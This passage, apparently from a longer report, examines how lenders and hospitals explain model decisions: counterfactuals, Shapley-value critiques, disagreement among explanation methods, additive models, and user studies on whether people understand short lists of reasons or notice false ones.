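To find the nearest counterfactual, a lender also needs a common scale for different features. It often divides each change by how much the feature typically varies in its data. The new applicant could be approved with 50 points less utilization or 15 more years of history. If the typical variation is 20 points and 5 years, the distances are 2.5 and 3, and the lender would recommend lowering her utilization. If another lender's typical variation is 15 points and 6 years, the distances are 3.3 and 2.5, and that lender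 would tell her to wait 15 years. Barocas and colleagues argue that such scales reflect the data and not how hard a change is for the person.

They describe several other assumptions that may not hold. The lender may retrain its model before she reapplies. If the model isn't monotonic, she could overshoot the target and end up worse off. The lender also sets interest rates, so a change that gets her an expensive loan may be no use if she wants a cheap one. She may also have good reasons outside credit for ignoring the advice, such as a new job with better health insurance.

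Principal reasons share some of these problems, but Barocas and colleagues stress that they have a different purpose from counterfactuals. Principal reasons identify what counted most against the applicant, whether or not she can change it, while counterfactuals give her guidance for next time. A counterfactual that points to something she can change could hide the fact that the decision depended mainly on a characteristic she can't change, such as race.

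A lender that chooses among many counterfactuals can also pick the one that suits its interests. In a notice meant to discourage discrimination, it therefore seems better to add a counterfactual to the principal reasons than to replace them with one.

### Contributions for features that could not change the outcome

The new applicant's late payment contributes +0.8 but belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call such a feature irrelevant in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and argue that its contribution should be zero. They regard nonzero contributions from irrelevant features as a fundamental flaw in using Shapley values for explanations.

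Their simplest example is a model with three yes-or-no features. In lending terms, suppose a model approves homeowners if their debts are low, and renters if they have a steady job. It refuses a homeowner with high debts and a steady job. Her job can't change that, because it matters only for renters. Yet if all combinations of the three features are equally likely in the reference group, her job has a Shapley value of +1/8 for approval, compared with −3/8 for her debts and −1/4 for owning a home.

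A relevant feature can also get a contribution of zero. Suppose a homeowner with low debts and a steady job is approved, and home ownership and low debts together form one of the minimal sufficient subsets. Her home ownership still gets a Shapley value of zero because two effects cancel out. Owning a home raises the average approval rate if only her low debts are known, and lowers it by the same amount if only her steady job is known.

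*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones by Shapley value in models with any number of yes-or-no features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value, ignoring signs. A notice based on that ranking could list first a feature that had no bearing on the decision.

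Camburu and colleagues had already described a distinction that helps answer this objection. Shapley values measure a feature's average importance across many combinations of features, whereas minimal sufficient subsets show what matters for one record as it stands. The refused homeowner's job has a contribution of 1/8 because half of the reference group rents. If the lender compares her only with other homeowners, it drops to zero.

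"Irrelevant" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The new applicant's late payment couldn't have changed her refusal by itself, but it determines whether she has to lower her utilization to 40% or to 67%. Its contribution of +0.8 is exact, and replacing it with zero would hide that useful information. The examples therefore show that not every feature with a contribution could have changed the outcome, but not that contributions misdescribe the score. People who read a notice may well care more about the outcome than the score, though.

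Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient subsets, giving more weight to smaller subsets. Irrelevant features would then always score zero. But the number of subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a lender with a large model may be unable to list them all.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network that classified defendants by their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that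 the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

Disagreement between explanation methods was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on the defendant dataset, which had seven. In an online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

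Newer evidence suggests that methods can agree on which features matter but disagree on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on 100 predictions from a credit risk model. The two methods share eight of their ten most important features, but the order differs (a rank correlation of 0.43), and LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranks eleventh under SHAP. These are average rankings, so they don't show how often applicants' notices would differ. The order would matter more for a notice limited to four reasons than for a screen showing ten.

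Contributions can change considerably with little effect on the ranking. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and divided the age feature into bands. KernelSHAP's contribution for age changed by more than its own sampling noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeated runs. Yet the rankings barely moved, and the top three features stayed the same. This result is more reassuring for short lists of reasons than that of Hwang and colleagues, who found large shifts when they banded age.

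Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the 2022 comparison, the slope of the output agreed strongly with a smoothed version of the slope, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the slope multiplied by the feature's value. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected because a slope describes the effect of a small change, while Integrated Gradients divides up the whole gap from the reference. A lender that needs to explain that gap has no reason to worry if a slope gives a different answer.

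Other disagreements come from approximation. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP library's rankings with exact Shapley rankings on six small datasets. The library put at least one pair of features in the wrong order for all but 113 of 3,200 records.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods of explaining them agree. This could make a developer's work easier, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate, because two methods can share the same error.

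The choice of model can also change the reasons without changing the prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models with equivalent predictions, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three SHAP features, and 8% had no top-three feature in common.

If an equally accurate model would have refused an applicant for other reasons, the reasons on her notice can still be correct, because the notice explains the model the lender used. But they describe how that lender scored her, so she can't conclude that they are what makes her a credit risk.

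### Models whose terms are exact

A lender can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing a model that doesn't need a separate explanation method. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built with a boosting technique similar to the one behind gradient-boosted trees. It learns a curve for each feature and, if the developer allows it, extra terms for some pairs of features:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

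Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is the term for features i and j together. To score an applicant, the software looks up each term and adds them. Without pair terms, a feature's contribution is the difference between the applicant's value on that feature's curve and the reference's. The lender doesn't have to fill in absent features or deal with sampling error.

The terms are also the steps of the calculation, so describing the model's behaviour comes close to describing its computation. The lender can see whether the utilization curve is rising, falling or flat at 60%. An auditor can inspect the terms too, instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations, which can be manipulated to misrepresent a model.

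The main argument for more complex models is accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that they often predict better than simple ones, but Rudin denies that simple models have to be less accurate. Koklev's 2025 measurements of monotonic constraints don't show whether additive models are less accurate, because the constrained models could still contain complex interactions. A lender can measure the effect of using an additive model by training both types on its own data and comparing their accuracy and decisions.

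When features are correlated, models that make nearly the same predictions can give different reasons, even if their terms are exact. Suppose utilization and card balance are so closely related in the training data that either can replace the other. One additive model might give a refused applicant +1.2 for utilization and nothing for her balance, while another gives +0.6 for each. Both sets of terms would be exact and the predictions would be almost the same, but the notices would differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, or strongly related in this way, no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It reports that the top SHAP feature of gradient-boosted models changed in 68% of 77 public datasets.

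Pair terms again raise the question of how to divide a joint effect. In the earlier example, a developer could write the joint effect of a short history and high utilization as a single pair term of 4. The model would give exactly the same scores with a term of 2 for each problem and a pair term of −2 that applies when someone has only one of them. An applicant with both problems would get one joint contribution of 4 in the first version and two separate contributions of 2 in the second. Software can choose a version by a fixed convention, but the lender still has to decide whether the notice should name the features separately or as a combination.

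Shortening the list can also undo much of the benefit of using an additive model. The applicant with sixteen contributions was scored by such a model, but a list of her four largest contributions still left out almost half of the net gap.

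## What users understand and do with a short list of reasons

A lender can test its reasons against the model without showing them to anyone, but researchers need experiments with people to find out what readers do with the reasons. These experiments measure four outcomes. Comprehension is whether people can answer questions about the model or predict its output. Satisfaction is how much they like the explanation or feel they understand it. Reliance is how closely they follow the model's predictions, and error detection is whether they depart from a prediction that is badly wrong. A display can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

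### Longer explanations

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) reports experiments with explanations that varied in the number of lines, the number of terms in a line, the number of new concepts and how often terms reappeared. People took longer and were less satisfied as the explanations became more complex, and extra lines slowed them down the most. Accuracy tended to fall with length, but the effect was much weaker. The researchers concluded that people deal with a harder explanation by spending more time on it.

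If the main effect of a longer explanation is that it takes more time to read, length matters less to an applicant who reads one letter than to a nurse or child welfare screener who reads explanations all day. But an applicant can stop reading after the second reason, unlike participants in an experiment, who have to finish the task.

The explanations in these experiments were sets of if-then rules rather than feature contributions, so the results apply only loosely to lists of reasons. Some rules defined a new concept from several conditions and then referred to it by name, much as a lender groups twelve monthly balances under "card balances". Making such concepts explicit consistently increased response times, although it may have improved accuracy a little. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a follow-up, tests the opposite hypothesis, that explicit concepts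 save time compared with long clauses that contain them implicitly. Grouping still seems right for the monthly balances, but readers may need a moment to work out what a group covers.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured comprehension, reliance and error detection separately. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some participants had a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage) and others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and the rest saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the two models gave the same rounded predictions.

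The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, each person assessed twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

| Outcome | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Distance between the participant's guess and the model's prediction | Smallest for people who saw two coefficients (p < 0.001) |
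| Reliance | Distance between the participant's price estimate and the prediction, for ordinary apartments | No significant difference between two visible coefficients and eight hidden ones (p = 0.5) |
| Error detection | The same distance, for an apartment where the prediction was far too high | Smaller for people who saw coefficients, so they corrected the error less (p = 0.003) |

People who saw two coefficients didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw none of the eight. This is disappointing because participants would have been more accurate on average if they had followed the model. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of $50,000 with 80% probability, so they could have missed a smaller effect. People who saw two coefficients said they were slightly more confident in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference was no longer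 significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

The error came from the model's coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it didn't account for how few people would live there. Participants who saw the coefficient could have worked out what had gone wrong, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who didn't see it. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the distance from the prediction did not differ significantly between the groups. The second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels, produced a similar pattern.

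Two later experiments suggest why the coefficients made people worse at detecting errors. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance, a score of 0.5. Again, people who saw two coefficients and people who had eight hidden from them did not differ meaningfully in reliance. But people who saw coefficients corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual configuration, and the note almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing coefficients.

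Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that participants were too occupied with the model's details to notice the odd apartment. The researchers reanalysed the first two experiments and found that people who saw eight coefficients had done worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. They hadn't planned this analysis, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

These findings suggest two changes that could help a screener more than a shorter list would. She could record her own view of a case before seeing the score, and the software could warn her when a record is unusual. It is uncertain whether professionals would respond like laypeople estimating apartment prices.

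None of the experiments described here shows what happens when a lender drops small contributions. The two-feature model's list of coefficients was complete, whereas a lender that showed two contributions from an eight-feature model would leave out six. To isolate the effect of a cut-off rule, researchers would have to keep the model and its predictions the same and vary only how many contributions people see, or whether they see the omitted remainder.

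The applicant with sixteen contributions would make a suitable test case. Researchers could show one group of participants her four largest contributions, a second group the same four plus a line for all other factors (+0.96), and a third group the list with her monthly balances grouped. They could then ask each group whether the named features alone would have led to a refusal. The four largest would not have, but participants who see only those four seem likely to say they would.

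### Feeling informed

People often overestimate how well they understand feature contributions. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* tested a display of SHAP values with 16 people who had at least a graduate degree. They played private lenders judging the risk that borrowers would default. The display coloured each of the model's seven features red if it raised the risk or green if it lowered it, and charts showed how much each value usually contributed. Participants could also call up explanations in plain language.

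After 10 to 15 minutes with the display, 11 of the 16 participants said they understood at least which features mattered more than others. Chromik then asked all 16 to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Only six of the 11 scored above the average for random guessing, and six of the 16 scored below it. One participant said that the red and green had "seemed simple and helpful at first" but that the features appeared to be related in random ways.

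The study was small and had no comparison group. The quiz also tested whether people could apply the model's general pattern to new borrowers, which is harder than reading the reasons for one prediction. Even so, the study shows that people's own reports of understanding can be unreliable. Specialists can have the same problem. Chromik cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which machine learning experts misunderstood SHAP charts and often took them at face value.

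Bove and colleagues measured comprehension and satisfaction in the same experiment and got different results for the two. They asked 80 volunteers aged 18 to 35 to advise a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. All of them saw each feature's contribution on a separate card. Half also got context: an introduction to how the system sets prices, a sentence from an insurance expert about why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model did not use gender. Half could explore the explanation by reordering the cards and looking up the price for other values, such as a different car. A quarter of the volunteers had both additions and a quarter had neither.

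The volunteers then judged 22 statements about the explanation as true or false, or said they didn't know. They also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Addition to the display | Correct answers out of 22, with and without it | Satisfaction, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 15.49 and 14.34 (p = 0.06) | 4.68 and 3.96 (p = 0.0003) |
| Exploration | 14.68 and 15.13 (not significant) | 4.53 and 4.11 (p = 0.03) |

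Someone who guessed true or false at random would get 11 right on average. Context raised satisfaction by about 0.9 standard deviations and comprehension by about 0.4, though the second effect could be due to chance. Exploration made people more satisfied without improving their answers. An insurer that measured only satisfaction would probably add both context and exploration, although the case that exploration helps people understand is weak.

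Bove and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues had earlier found the reverse, that letting people interact with a model improved their understanding but not their satisfaction. To explain the difference, Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. Given these opposite results, it is hard to predict users' understanding from their satisfaction, or vice versa.

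Ratings can also vary with the reader's expertise. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked ten novices and ten machine learning experts to use a no-code tool for explaining models. Sixteen of the 20 managed to produce and analyse a KernelSHAP explanation of a prediction, and all 20 did so for a global ranking of features. The novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably (p = 0.082), while the experts had more doubts about whether they were detailed and complete enough. With 20 people, the difference in ratings is only suggestive. If it is real, lay readers may rate explanations favourably partly because they don't know what is missing.

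Chromik's quiz is also a reason not to treat the higher self-ratings in the ContextualSHAP test as evidence of comprehension.

### Choosing understandable features before training

Readers can't understand a reason if they don't know what the feature means. A developer can leave obscure features out of the model instead of hiding them afterwards. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried this with data on phone customers who might switch companies and on patients who might smoke. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature and got 54 usable responses. They then took the ten features most useful for prediction, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those.

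In four comparisons with models that used the five most useful features, balanced accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in each group, here smokers and non-smokers.) Surprisingly, people rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest feature to understand in the medical data, probably because they didn't know the measurement scale. A familiar name is therefore not enough to make a feature clear, and a lender that writes "utilization 101%" may also need to explain the figure.

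The same researchers repeated the work with more raters and then tested the explanations on users, as they report in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. In the medical data, the model based only on usefulness relied on height, gender, haemoglobin, creatinine and a liver enzyme. The other model replaced the last two with age and weight. These are the balanced accuracies of the random forests:

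| Data | All features | Five most useful | Five useful and understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers (19 features) | 73.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Smoking (24 features) | 83.1% | 75.4% | 75.5% |

Models using five understandable features performed almost as well as models using the five most useful ones. In the smoking data, however, cutting the model to five features of either kind lowered performance by over 7 points. The researchers tuned only the smaller models, which should have favoured them, so the settings are unlikely to explain that drop.

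If a model uses only five features, its explanation can list all five and omit nothing, but the model loses accuracy by using so few. That would be a worthwhile trade for the phone customers, but for the patients the loss looks large. A lender can measure the loss on its own data before deciding whether to use such a model.

The benefit for users is less certain. In one test, 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the understandable features scored 1.0 points higher for the phone data and 0.1 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data, clearly more often than chance.

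Direct comparison is a more sensitive test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But both rely on what people said they understood. Readers may prefer "weight" to "creatinine" because the word is more familiar, even if it doesn't help them explain why the model predicted that someone smokes.

Leaving obscure features out of the model fits Regulation B better than hiding them from users does, because a lender may not replace the real reason with one that sounds more sensible. But the lender would still have to check whether any familiar feature used instead, such as the age feature that replaced a blood measurement in the smoking model, was lawful and fair to use.

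### The Epic Deterioration Index

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, the 31-measure score whose alerts go to a patient's nurse and physician. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) describes it as a logistic regression that shows users the relative contribution of each measure. Stanford's staff thought this was useful because it could help doctors and nurses agree about a patient's risk.

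Four general medical units at Stanford Hospital began using the index in 2021. When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, an alert prompted both of them to hold a short meeting with a checklist. They had to agree on the likely reason for the patient's decline, check items such as vital signs and oxygen needs, and decide on changes to her care.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates the result with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose highest score was just below the alert threshold of 65 with those who peaked just above it. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is probably much like one who peaks at 65.2, but only the second triggers an alert. If outcomes jump at 65, the likely cause is whatever starts at that score.

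Of the 9,938 patients admitted to these units, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The researchers estimated that, for patients at the threshold, escalations of care were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert than without it. An escalation was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The interval contained zero when the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The effect was no longer significant when they added deaths to the outcome (7.0 points), and deaths alone barely changed. However, they found no significant jump at 65 among patients whose scores the staff never saw, which makes it less likely that something else about a score of 65 caused the difference.

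Even if the whole effect is real, the study gives no evidence that the contributions caused any of it. If staff could see contributions for every patient, they were available on both sides of the alert threshold and can't by themselves explain a difference between the sides. If staff saw them only after an alert, they came with the alert, the meeting and the checklist, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers say they evaluated the whole package and did not try to identify which parts helped.

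The contributions may not have been prominent either. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the project's plan, describes alerts that would explain what "high risk" meant, how accurate the model was and what to do next, with no mention of contributions. The planners even withheld the numerical score because they thought the model was too inaccurate for small differences between high-risk patients to mean much.

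Stanford's account suggests that the meetings mattered more than the information. Staff had to hold a meeting whether or not they agreed with the model. Physicians often complained that they already knew what was in the alert, but Stanford found that they hadn't always acted on it. Nurses reported larger changes. Of the 30 who answered a survey, about 90% said the tool changed how they cared for patients, for example by leading them to check on flagged patients more often. An alert without reasons could have had the same effect.

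The quality of the predictions also makes it hard to attribute the benefit to insight into the model. At Stanford, only one in five alerts preceded an escalation within the next 6 to 18 hours, and the model missed four out of five patients who deteriorated. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 362,926 patient encounters, reports that the index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer. At the high-risk threshold, the index gave a median of one hour's warning, compared with eight hours for NEWS. A hospital that wants staff to see the reasons for a score could use NEWS and show the points for each measurement. (A gradient-boosted model did better than both, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result.)

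To learn what the contributions add, a hospital could send the same alert and require the same meeting every time, but show contributions for only a random half of the alerts. It could then compare how often the teams agreed on a cause, how quickly they acted and how the patients fared. The existing study shows that the package probably helped patients near the threshold, but it gives no evidence for or against showing the reasons.

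### Whether readers can spot a false reason

In the apartment experiments, the coefficients were accurate but the model's prediction was wrong. Participants could use what they knew about apartments to notice that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom home, yet those who saw the coefficients corrected the error less than those who didn't. Users have less to go on when a reason is false, because they would need to know how the model works. False reasons are therefore probably harder to notice than bad predictions, although these experiments didn't measure that.

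If an applicant's notice lists "late payments" and she has never paid late, she knows that either her record or the reason is wrong. If she did pay late, she can't tell whether that raised her predicted risk, lowered it or made no difference. She can judge the reason only by how plausible it sounds, and in the test of explanations by language models, most sign errors made the explanation more believable.

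Readers are even less able to notice that a reason is missing. The feature understandability study adapted a questionnaire for its participants and removed a statement that the explanation included only the most relevant variables. Participants never saw the full set of features, so they had no basis for judging that statement. Similarly, an applicant who reads that her card use and a recent credit application led to her refusal can't see that a bankruptcy was the fifth-largest contribution, or that twelve smaller contributions together outweighed those two.

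People who see many predictions have a better chance of noticing a wrong reason. A screener may notice that the same feature is shown raising one child's risk score and lowering another's. But interactions between features can produce that pattern in an accurate explanation, so she can't be sure there is an error. A display that lets her change a value and rerun the model would give her stronger evidence. But the change in the score may not match the contribution shown, so she could still reject a true reason or accept a false one.

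If readers mostly can't detect false reasons, high satisfaction and a lack of complaints are not evidence that the reasons are accurate. Having a caseworker review the reasons doesn't help much either, unless she can also test the model. Checking the reasons requires people who can rerun the model on the original records, such as the lender's staff or an outside auditor with access to both.

Applicants may not discover that a reason is false by acting on it. Suppose a notice wrongly blames an applicant's credit utilization, and she spends a year paying down her cards. If the lender refuses her again, she may not be able to tell whether the reason was false, her record changed in other ways, or the lender retrained its model. If the lender approves her, she will probably conclude that the reason was right, even if she was approved because an old late payment had dropped off her record.
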